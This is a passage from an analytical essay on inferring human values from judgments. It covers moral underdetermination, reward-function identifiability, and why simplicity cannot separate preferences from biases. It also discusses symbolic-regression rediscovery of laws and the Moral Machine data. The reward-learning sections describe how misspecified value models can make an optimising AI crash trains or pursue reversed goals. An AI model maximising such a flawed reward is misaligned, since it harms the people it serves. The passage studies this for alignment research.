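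Suppose people give verdicts on 100 moral cases and are wrong about 10 of them. The correct theory matches 90 of the verdicts. A rival theory that adds an exception for each of the 10 errors matches all 100, but it will also be wrong about any case that resembles one of those 10. Someone who judges theories by how many intuitions they match will choose the rival. A particularist can reply that the 10 verdicts were right and the simple theory was too crude. Nobody has an independent record of correct moral verdicts that could show who is right.

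It also matters whether the errors are random. Averaging over many raters removes most of the error if they make mistakes on different cases, but not if a heuristic biases them all in the same direction. Suppose that physical directness is morally irrelevant but makes people condemn an act more harshly. Asking another thousand people about the large man on the bridge would then make the mistaken judgment look better supported without correcting it.

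Greene (2017) suggests where shared errors are likely. Good intuitions need representative data and good training, but moral philosophers look for principles that avoid counterintuitive results even in unusual and often hypothetical cases, such as some trolley dilemmas, where people's experience is a poor guide. In public controversies, Greene worries more about training, because it may reinforce the differences between groups. On this view, intuitions about such dilemmas are themselves extrapolations, and a theory adjusted to fit them gives too much weight to the worst data.

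Errors that people share appear in the held-out judgments used to test a value model as well as in its training data. In the example, a model that had learned the correct theory would disagree with people on about one case in ten, while a model that had also learned their errors would score higher. Compact models have predicted at least one large set of moral choices about as well as neural networks. This shows that people's choices are regular, but not that the regularity is a sound guide to new cases.

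### Agreement that ends at the extremes

Even without errors in the data, ordinary cases may not be enough to choose between theories. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) starts from the fact that two quantities can be strongly correlated even though the people with the most of one rarely have the most of the other, as with grip strength and arm strength.

Suppose grip strength and arm strength both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9 (a figure made up for illustration). If two people are chosen at random, the one with the stronger grip will also have the stronger arm about 86% of the time. The person with the strongest grip out of a million will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Their expected arm strength is 0.9 times that, or 4.4 standard deviations above average, and about six people in a million have stronger arms than that.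 So the strongest grip and the strongest arm probably belong to different people.

Alexander argues that the word "happiness", like "strength", covers several correlated things. For happiness, these include positive emotions, satisfaction with life and a sense of meaning. They mostly go together in everyday comparisons, so people rarely need to decide which one they mean. In extreme cases they don't, and people who used the word in the same way disagree about who is happier. Moral theories also agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. A theory that values only pleasure and one that values a meaningful life will both recommend curing a painful disease. Alexander considers the extreme case of turning all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue that feels nothing but euphoria, which only the pleasure theory could recommend.

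Averaging over more raters would not help here, because the judgments about ordinary cases are correct on either theory. This is a form of underdetermination, in which incompatible models fit the available data equally well. The problem is most serious when someone uses a score to search for the best option, because the search leads to extreme cases.

Some concepts extend to new situations better than others. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discusses this difference in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. When relativity replaced Newtonian physics, the old concept of energy no longer quite worked, but it had one clear successor. The everyday idea of temperature had at least two successors, the physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the sensation of heat that neuroscience studies. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder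 than a wooden one at the same physical temperature, so whether it is "really" colder depends on which successor a person means.

Armstrong warns that physics may give a misleading impression of how often there is a single successor, because physicists may have discarded the alternatives. He also gives an example closer to value models, in which an AI system learns to reward pictures of smiling people, and every such picture has "happy" written on it while the others have "sad". The expression and the word always go together, so the rewards fit either. Once the system can change the text, the word may no longer match the expression, and the original labels don't determine whether the reward extends to smiling faces or to the word "happy".

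### Is there a correct extrapolation?

Moral realists hold that an unfamiliar case has a right answer whatever anyone thinks about it. On this view, people's judgments are evidence of moral facts, as stopwatch readings are evidence of a pendulum's motion. Moral facts need not follow a compact rule. They would if being right were the same as maximising happiness, but John McDowell and David McNaughton combined realism with sympathy for particularism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A developer also can't learn from realism which extrapolation is correct. If two theories fit all the judgments equally well, the training data can't show which of them, if either, is true.

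Constructivists hold that the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure or standpoint would yield. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, argues that following Kant's categorical imperative is part of what it is to be a rational agent. Under that imperative, people should act only on rules they could will as universal laws. If she is right, the principle applies in every situation an agent could meet, however strange. Other procedures start from the values people happen to have, and the result may then depend on how the procedure runs. Armstrong mentions one that extends people's everyday preferences and then fits them to people's preferences about what to prefer, and another that reverses the order. He says nobody knows yet which would turn out better. A constructivist who favours such a procedure has to defend its details before there is a definite answer for a value model to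 get right.

Armstrong, a moderate sceptic, doubts that human values have a uniquely correct extrapolation. He thinks that people have pieces of values, formed in many real and imagined environments, that contradict one another when someone tries to formalise them, and that no true essence of human value lies behind them. He still regards some extensions as better than others. His favourite success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote the phrase did not intend.

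Armstrong has a harder time than a realist explaining why that counts as a success and not just as the reading that prevailed. The realist can say that women were always entitled to vote, and a constructivist can say that the founders' own reasons, consistently applied, led to that conclusion. By Armstrong's more practical standard, good extensions allow people to survive and flourish, though he accepts that "flourishing" itself needs extending to unfamiliar futures. He proposes that the AI system detect when features that used to go together have separated, and produce several candidate extensions of its reward. In the example of the pictures, one candidate would follow the faces and another the text, and the choice between them would not have to rest on the labels alone.

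## Why can models that fit the same judgments disagree elsewhere?

Suppose a value model has to rank rescue plans. Each plan saves between 1 and 10 lives and either respects everyone's rights or violates one person's, which gives 20 options and 190 pairs. Model A ranks every plan without a violation above every plan with one, and goes by the number of lives saved only when both plans have a violation or neither does. Model B scores each plan as n − 15v, where n is the number of lives saved and v is 1 if the plan has a violation and 0 if it doesn't.

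In model B, plans without a violation score from 1 to 10, and plans with one score from −14 to −5. The two models therefore agree on all 190 pairs. They disagree on the choice between a plan that saves 17 lives but violates a right and a plan that saves 1 life and violates none. Model B scores the first plan 2 and the second 1, so it ranks the first plan higher, while model A still rules that plan out.

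Both models are compact rules. In Dancy's terms, A contains an absolute principle and B a contributory one, so a learner that avoids every shortcut can still end up with the wrong principle. Any penalty above 9, not just 15, gives the same 190 rankings, so infinitely many models fit the judgments. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports an argument by Arvan (2024) that reliable alignment is provably impossible, partly because infinitely many misaligned functions fit any finite data. But the same reasoning would rule out reliable extrapolation in physics, where infinitely many curves also fit any finite data and physicists still extrapolate successfully. It matters more which of the fitting models a learner picks and whether further data could correct the choice.

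### What noisy choices reveal

Raters are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency can help show whether they judge as A or B does. If B's scores are Bradley-Terry scores, someone who judges as B does will sometimes pick the lower-scoring plan. Among pairs in which only one plan involves a violation, the smallest gap is 6, between saving 1 life without a violation (a score of 1) and saving 10 lives with one (−5). That person would choose the violation there with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 1 in 400, while someone who judges as A does would never choose it.

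An experimenter who asked only about this pair would need about 1,200 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one such choice. If raters saw random pairs from the 190, they would choose a violation over a plan without one about once in 31,000 comparisons. If raters also press the wrong button 1% of the time, the violation wins on the most informative pair 1.00% of the time under A and 1.24% under B. Telling those rates apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 20,000 answers. If the penalty were 30 instead of 15, the smallest gap would be 21, and even without slips raters would choose the violation less than once in a billion comparisons.

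Actual preference data are much noisier than this. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing only the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's judgment of harm on nearly one prompt in five. A signal of 1 in 400 would be very hard to find in such data.

### What unlimited data would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains ambiguous about a reward function however much data a learner has. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each move. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce exactly the same data.

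Suppose that raters compare every possible sequence of moves, including short fragments, and that their mistakes follow a Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The data then determine the reward of every move except the impossible ones. Perfectly consistent raters would reveal less, because their choices show which sequence is better but not by how much. In the rescue plans, too, only the occasional reversal reveals the size of the penalty.

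If raters compare only complete sequences, a learner can also add a bonus for entering a state and take it back on leaving. With the usual discounting of future rewards, these bonuses cancel over the whole sequence. This ambiguity is harmless because the same behaviour remains best. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they show only which outcome is better, and choosing well under uncertainty requires knowing how much better it is.

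The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y the other half, and a learner sees only someone's behaviour, which depends on the action's average reward. A reward of 10 for X and 0 for Y gives an average of 5, and so does 0 for X and 10 for Y. If the probability of X later rises to 90%, the action's average reward is 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any values we choose for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and produces those values. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the outcome, not only on the action.

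Asking raters to compare X with Y directly would remove this ambiguity. But no comparison constrains the reward for situations that could not occur in training, like the plan that saves 17 lives. The reward there depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, or how it tends to generalise when the data leave several answers open.

These theorems make the learner's task easier by assuming infinite data and by assuming that people produce the data exactly as the learning method models it. Skalse and colleagues note that neither assumption holds in practice.

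### Small errors and bad optima

When the data don't fully determine a reward model, even a model with very few errors can be unsafe, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, and the last one makes two trains crash. A learned value function matches the first three values exactly but gives the crash 1.0, so a system that maximises this function will crash the trains.

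With more switches, the error can be a much smaller share of the settings. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and if people regard none of them as perfect, one wrong value is enough to make the model rate the worst setting highest. A test on a thousand random settings would find that error about one time in a thousand. Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously. However small the permitted rate and size of disagreement, some value function passes the test and still has its maximum at the worst possible state, because it follows the true values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at that state.

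In another of their results, which is closer to the rescue plans, the learned function responds in the right direction to everything people care about but trades those things off at different rates. For example, a restaurant's AI system might correctly value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some functions of this kind still make it best to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely. Versions of model B with penalties of 15 and 30 also differ in their trade-off rates.

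These proofs show that bad functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that risk would require knowing which functions training favours. Cross and colleagues call their own spike unnatural and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose an action from the top fraction instead of taking the best one.

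*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, some errors in the reward are harmless and others are useful. Mediocre answers with middling scores can hold up training for a long time, so scoring them too low can speed it up. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at the higher level can train a language model much more slowly than one at the lower level. The slower model's scores vary too little across the answers that the language model gives at the start of training. Accuracy on pairs of answers is therefore an unreliable guide even to how well a reward model works in training.

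### Simplicity does not separate preferences from irrationality

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest theory is not enough to work out what people want, because people do not always act on what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and limitation. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't recover the reward function, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour. Someone who always picks the rescue plan that violates no rights may value rights and choose well, or may value violations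 and choose badly every time.

Results of this kind, which computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems, normally lose their force once a learner prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations come out as very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
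- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always gets it wrong.

Each of these programs is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter than that description. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same length. It predicts the same behaviour because the two reversals cancel. A system that adopted the reversed explanation would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

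The success of Occam's razor in physics doesn't show that it will work for value learning. Anybody could add two cancelling reversals to a theory in physics, but physicists use the whole theory to make predictions, so the reversals never matter. A value learner extracts the reward function and maximises it without the human planner, which leaves only one of the reversals in place.

Armstrong and Mindermann have a weaker case for their further claim that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They present it as a conjecture, supported by how many biases people have and how much people disagree about what is rational. If the shortest description of human behaviour turned out to refer to goals and limitations, the sensible explanation would be about as short as the absurd ones, and simplicity could not decide between them. Program length also depends on the programming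 language, so the argument applies only to reasonable languages, which have no settled definition. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest has to come from a source other than behaviour.

People often agree about what someone else prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Developers of reward models make such an assumption when they use the Bradley-Terry formula, under which a rater usually picks the answer they value more and errs at random. This rules out the possibility that raters consistently pick the answer they value less, but it also means that the reward model treats any systematic mistake as a preference.

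### Predicting judgments includes predicting mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it an open problem to infer from this any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. More accurate prediction would not help, because a perfect predictor only imitates the person. To do better than people, a system needs a model of their errors to determine which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano thinks writing down such a model is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving between two points, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

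A learner with a wrong model of human error can become confident in a false conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans show this in an essay on misspecified models, whose assumptions exclude the truth. They simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One version of the learner assumed that Alice acts in her own best interest apart from random noise. After six days, it was very confident that she did not care about the task. Another version allowed that she might give too much weight to immediate effort, as procrastinators do, and it never became confident that she did not care.

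Choosing between models by their accuracy can favour the wrong one. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person pursues the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. The first model would then be chosen, and it would predict that the person keeps doing boring work even after a short cut to the goal appears.

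A wider range of test cases would expose that mistake, but it would not help with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking would correctly predict what he does in many altered circumstances, so it passes Woodward's test as an account of his behaviour, but it may still be wrong about his values. Steinhardt and Evans point out that people decide such cases by what they know about addiction. Support for counterfactuals is one mark of a principle, so it can show that a model has found a principle behind people's choices, but it does not show that the principle is one of their values.

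Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but the person mistakes 40% of its failures for successes and so learns as if it succeeded 70% of the time. An unbiased person whose option actually succeeded 70% of the time would choose in exactly the same pattern. An observer who sees the choices but not the outcomes can only guess which of the two they are watching, however long they watch.

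### Modelling what evaluators believe

Some mistakes come from a rater's false beliefs about the case. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened, so the positive feedback would count in favour of grasping the ball.

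In their model, an evaluator gives each feature of a case a fixed weight:

feedback = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its weight)

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)

If the learner knows what the evaluator believed about each case, every piece of feedback is an equation in the unknown weights. The learner can solve for all the weights if the believed features vary enough across the cases.

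Lang and Forré apply this to an evaluator of computer code who misses a security vulnerability in an otherwise valid program. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, a value function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them. Suppose instead that the evaluator notices the vulnerability in a second, otherwise identical program. If the first program gets 3 and the second −2 (invented scores), the weight of a vulnerability must be −5. Since the first program has one too, its true value is also −2, although the evaluator gave it 3 and never discovered the mistake.

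The method requires the learner to know in advance which features matter, how strongly each is really present, and what the evaluator believed about them. To correct the first program's score, the learner must already know about the vulnerability that the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a broader model that can represent everything the evaluator's true beliefs and values might imply, as long as the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of large pretrained models, but this proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments. The fixed weights also restrict the method, because if Dancy is right about the holism of reasons, the learner needs separate features for being considerate to a friend and being considerate to a torturer.

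### Assumptions that restore an answer

Prior knowledge about values can replace some of the data. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a learner uses a child's reactions to four stories to work out how much the child likes each of four features. Three stories are enough if the learner correctly assumes that the child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as the child likes scary stories. If that assumption is false, the learner will get a definite but wrong answer.

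Developers can also assume that some choices are less reliable than others. The usual formula multiplies the difference between two scores by a rationality parameter, and a value near zero makes a choice count as almost random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies this parameter, using a language model to detect where known psychological biases apply. Reward learning improved even when detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, since the language model can override what a person explicitly chose.

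Asking people better questions requires less trust in a theory of human error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who neglect some features of a task when demonstrating it to a robot, which leaves the weights of those features uncertain. The robot explains what is unclear, and people give extra demonstrations aimed at those features. This works only for features that the robot already represents. For the rescue plans, a developer could ask about saving 17 lives with a violation. Someone who accepts the violation, unless by mistake, is not following model A. A refusal rules out only penalties below 16, and no finite number of refusals would establish that the person would never permit a violation.

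A more intrusive method is to interfere with what people experience. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a person with a strong enough prior belief in it explains the failures away and continues. The test needs a finite number of failures, which the observer can compute in advance, but each failure does some harm, and people may reasonably object to an AI system that sabotages their choices to test them. The method can also fail to detect a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. A person who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes sees a run of forced failures just as an unbiased person does.

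Steinhardt and Evans mention a different assumption, that people's choices come closer to their values when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried the options out. A learner could then aim to predict those choices, and if Bob would reject cigarettes on reflection, his smoking would no longer count as evidence that he values it. Such judgments are expensive to collect, and the assumption doesn't specify how much reflection is enough. It also presupposes that reflection reveals a preference that already exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that in many domains no preference exists before someone asks the question, and in those domains the way a developer sets up the reflection may partly determine the answer.

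## When has a compact law been recovered from data?

Computer programs have recovered known physical laws from data, even though infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of observations. They have done this mainly through symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer only adjusts its numbers. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, including which quantities to use and whether to add, multiply or divide them. Researchers have since run related searches on human choices, including moral ones.

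### How symbolic regression works

Many of these programs imitate natural selection. They start with a population of candidate formulas, built from the measured quantities, constants and basic operations, and check how far each one's predictions are from the data. They keep the better formulas and make altered copies of them. A mutation may turn a plus sign into a multiplication sign, add a term, or replace part of a formula with a constant. Recombination inserts a piece of one formula into another. The programs then adjust the constants, score the new formulas and repeat, sometimes testing more than a hundred million candidates.

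Longer formulas can nearly always be made to fit better, if only because they can fit the noise. The program therefore also measures complexity, by counting the operations, constants and variables in each formula, and reports the best formula at each level. To choose among these, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, look for the one that reduces the error most for the complexity it adds:

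score = (fall in the logarithm of the error) / (rise in complexity)

In one of their examples, a simulated two-dimensional world, the attraction between two bodies is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. Below, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations, and m₂ is the mass of the pulling body. Each score is calculated from the published errors by comparing a formula with the next simpler one on the full list.

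| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15.6 m₂Δx / r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (10.7 Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| (4.55 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected formula has complexity 16 and the right form. Multiplying Δy by the mass as well cut the error by four fifths. Adding a constant after that cut it by only another tenth, which isn't enough to justify the extra length.

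The search quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Suppose a relationship contains two unknown functions, with a billion candidates for each. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. If a neural network learns the two functions first, the search can take them one at a time and consider only two billion candidates.

### Formulas from inside a network

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, a neural network that represents a system as objects joined by links. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of objects. The network adds up the messages that reach each object, and another part uses the total to predict the object's acceleration. This resembles mechanics, where the sum of the forces on a body determines its acceleration. They trained these networks on simulations of four or eight particles, then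 ran symbolic regression on the part that computes the messages.

Whether the method recovered the force law depended on how tightly the messages were constrained. The eight test cases covered four kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions. When a message could use 100 numbers freely, the method recovered the law in none of the cases. When each message was limited to two or three numbers, one for each dimension of space, it recovered the law in all eight. With a penalty on large message values instead, it succeeded in six.

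The unrestricted networks predicted about as well as the others. For gravity-like forces in two dimensions, the error was 1.6 whether the network had 100 free numbers or two. Predictive accuracy therefore did not indicate whether a law could be read out of the network. The unrestricted networks may still have computed the force but spread it across their 100 numbers, where the search could not find it.

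The same method also produced a formula that nobody knew in advance. Cranmer and colleagues took a simulated universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, and tried to predict how far the density of matter at each halo exceeds the average. A formula designed by hand had an average error of 0.121. The search found one with an error of 0.088:

excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = sum over neighbouring halos of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇)

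M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, r is the distance to that neighbour, and the Cs are fitted constants.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos to compare the formula with the network outside the training range. The search found the same form again. The network was more accurate on the training halos, with an error of 0.063 compared with 0.081 for the formula. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

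This result comes from one split of one simulation, but it directly shows that a short formula can extrapolate better than the network it came from. The formula is still a phenomenological regularity rather than a principle. It summarizes the outcome of gravity shaping the halos, and it happened to hold a little beyond the cases it came from. Its fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, which does not resemble a law of force. With that exponent, a neighbour's contribution falls from 89% of its full value to 13% as its distance increases from 10% below a threshold to 10% above it. In effect, the formula adds up the mass within a fixed radius, much as the hand-designed one did.

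### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the real solar system. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and validated on the last three. The positions come from NASA, which calculates them from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they are much cleaner than raw telescope readings.

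The researchers built a good deal of physics into the network:

- The solar system consists of separate bodies, and a force may act between any two of them.
- The two forces within a pair are equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law.
- The forces on a body add up, and dividing the total by a single number for that body gives its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, with the number playing the part of mass.
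- Only relative positions matter. Random rotations of the training data also pushed the network to treat all directions alike.

What remained was to find how the force depends on distance and mass, and what the masses are. Even here the researchers helped, by giving the search the distance between bodies as a ready-made quantity and allowing it only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best score was

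F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation, since dividing **r** by r³ leaves a direction and a strength of 1/r².

The fitted masses had an average error of 9.1% when the network computed the forces. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the real ones after several months, but the formula with the refitted masses followed the real orbits as closely as Newton's law did with the correct masses.

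Some masses stayed uncertain even with the right law. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their masses affect little else in the data, and many different values fit almost equally well.

The three validation years contain the same bodies on much the same orbits, so they test the formula within its training range. Lemos and colleagues argue that the formula should hold at any scale because it is correct, and that it could model a galaxy, which the network could not. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from three centuries of astronomy, not from their experiment. They also state that they could recover the law only because of the assumptions they built in. Kepler and Newton had to work out many of those assumptions as well as the formula.

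### Language models as law-finders in 2026

Language models now do parts of this search. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) explains that FunSearch keeps the evolutionary cycle but uses a language model to write the mutations and a scoring program to discard the bad ones. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a language model to produce formulas directly from data. On a standard set of physics equations, the model recovered the exact form of the formula, apart from the constants, in 58% of cases.

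Well-known equations are a weak test of discovery because a language model may remember them. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore added new terms to a published formula for each of 118 problems from six sciences, and hid the altered law in a simulator that the models could query. OpenAI's GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems. It did almost as well (39%) on problems where none of the 14 models tested could reproduce the published formula from memory, so memory explains little of its success. Most of the other models did far worse. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light dims as it passes through a material, all 14 models found the published part but none found all the added terms.

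In a second test, the models proposed laws for real data, and Huang and colleagues scored each law on its fit to held-out data and on whether it respected known scientific constraints. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law also respected the constraints better in only 53.6% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, where chance would give 50%. The figure rose only to 66% when the difference in fit was large. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

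*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 22 invented worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. To pass, a model had to both predict the motion of new particles and explain the physics correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed half the worlds within five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model tested but passed only 36%. The researchers think it tended to settle on a law early and then keep adjusting its numbers. Other models have since overtaken both.

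In those tests, the models were told that there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms where one physical law had been changed and gave them no task. GPT-6 Astra identified the changed law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it to look for a law and gave it a clue.

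Machines have clearly become better at finding laws, and GPT-6 did much better than its predecessor on the altered laws. But these researchers could tell a correct law from a good fit only because they had written the law themselves or had scientific constraints to check it against. Someone searching for the principles behind moral judgments has no known answer to compare their results with.

### Fifteen million moral choices

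The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their first model gave each group a value:

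value of a group = sum of its members' individual values − penalties

The model applied one penalty to a group's value if the car had to swerve to save the group, and another if the group was crossing illegally. It used the difference between the two groups' values to calculate the probability of saving each group, with the same logistic formula that reward models use. With 22 adjustable numbers, the model predicted 75.6% of held-out choices, compared with 76.8% for a neural network with more than 3,000.

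The researchers used the network to find what the simple model was missing, because many of the largest gaps between the simple model and the data were noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network predicted that 17% would do so in the first dilemma, which is far more believable than the recorded figure.

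Comparing the simple model with the network revealed an omission in the simple model. In some dilemmas, the car is heading for a person crossing illegally, and swerving would kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these, 30% of 2,541 people chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27% and the simple model 70%, because the simple model's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, then added others. After four rounds, the simple model predicted 76.8% of choices, the same as the network. The most any model could achieve on these data is 80.4%, by predicting the majority answer to every dilemma.

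Adding the human-animal rule and five others in the first round raised overall accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.0%, although the model had been wrong by 40 percentage points on some dilemmas.

Agrawal and colleagues then checked three of their findings in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. People saved criminals over dogs less often than they saved other humans over dogs, as the model had suggested. Another experiment tested whether the values of a group's members add up. Suppose one group is a girl and the other an old woman. If values add, putting another woman in both groups should change nothing, since she contributes equally to each side. People's choices stayed about the same unless the girl's group was crossing illegally, in which case they were less willing to save it once it included an adult. The researchers suggest that people excuse children who break a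 traffic rule but not the adults with them. Three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and so was one of the eight they had expected not to find.

These experiments show that the findings were not accidents of one dataset. They did not test extrapolation, because they used the same kind of dilemma, with the same cars, crossings and characters.

### Short programs for learning from reward

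Similar work exists on non-moral choices. Peterson and colleagues (2021) used large-scale experiments and machine learning to look for theories of how people make risky choices. Castro and colleagues (2025) searched for short computer programs that predict a person's or animal's next choice from its earlier choices and rewards, but the programs predicted less accurately than neural networks.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite such programs and kept the ones that fitted best. They used five datasets, one each from humans, monkeys and flies and two from rats, and tested the programs on subjects left out of the search. On average, the best programs predicted choices as well as neural networks did, though they were 0.9 percentage points behind on the human data.

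But those programs were long and repetitive. By a standard estimate of the effort needed to understand a program, they were about 13 times as complex as the models that experts had written by hand. The researchers then asked for simpler programs and accepted some loss of fit. The simplest were easier to understand than the experts' models, but no short program matched the network. Nearly all the programs, simplified or not, still predicted better than the experts' models.

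The short programs did lead to a discovery. In the human experiment, people repeatedly chose one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. In standard theories, people gradually update their estimate of each key's value, so a high reward a few turns ago should still make them favour that key. In the programs, the latest reward from a key replaces its old value, while the values of the other keys drift towards the recent average. If people learn this way, only the latest reward should encourage them to repeat a choice, and earlier ones should encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found that pattern.

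The programs had been fitted to data that already contained the pattern, so finding it was not a test on a new task. Language models also wrote the programs, which made familiar ideas more likely to appear. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that a search led by a language model inherits biases from the model's training data, while symbolic regression is less subject to these biases but can express fewer kinds of model.

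### A principle or a neat summary?

Newton's law has all four marks of a principle: compression, range, support for counterfactuals and reuse on new questions. The Moral Machine model has some of them. It reduces millions of choices to a readable list of values and rules, although the list grew with each round as the researchers added exceptions and combinations. It also supports counterfactuals to some extent, because the original experiment varied the characters' age, sex, fitness and status. The model's numbers therefore describe how changing one of these affects people's choices, not just how they correlate.

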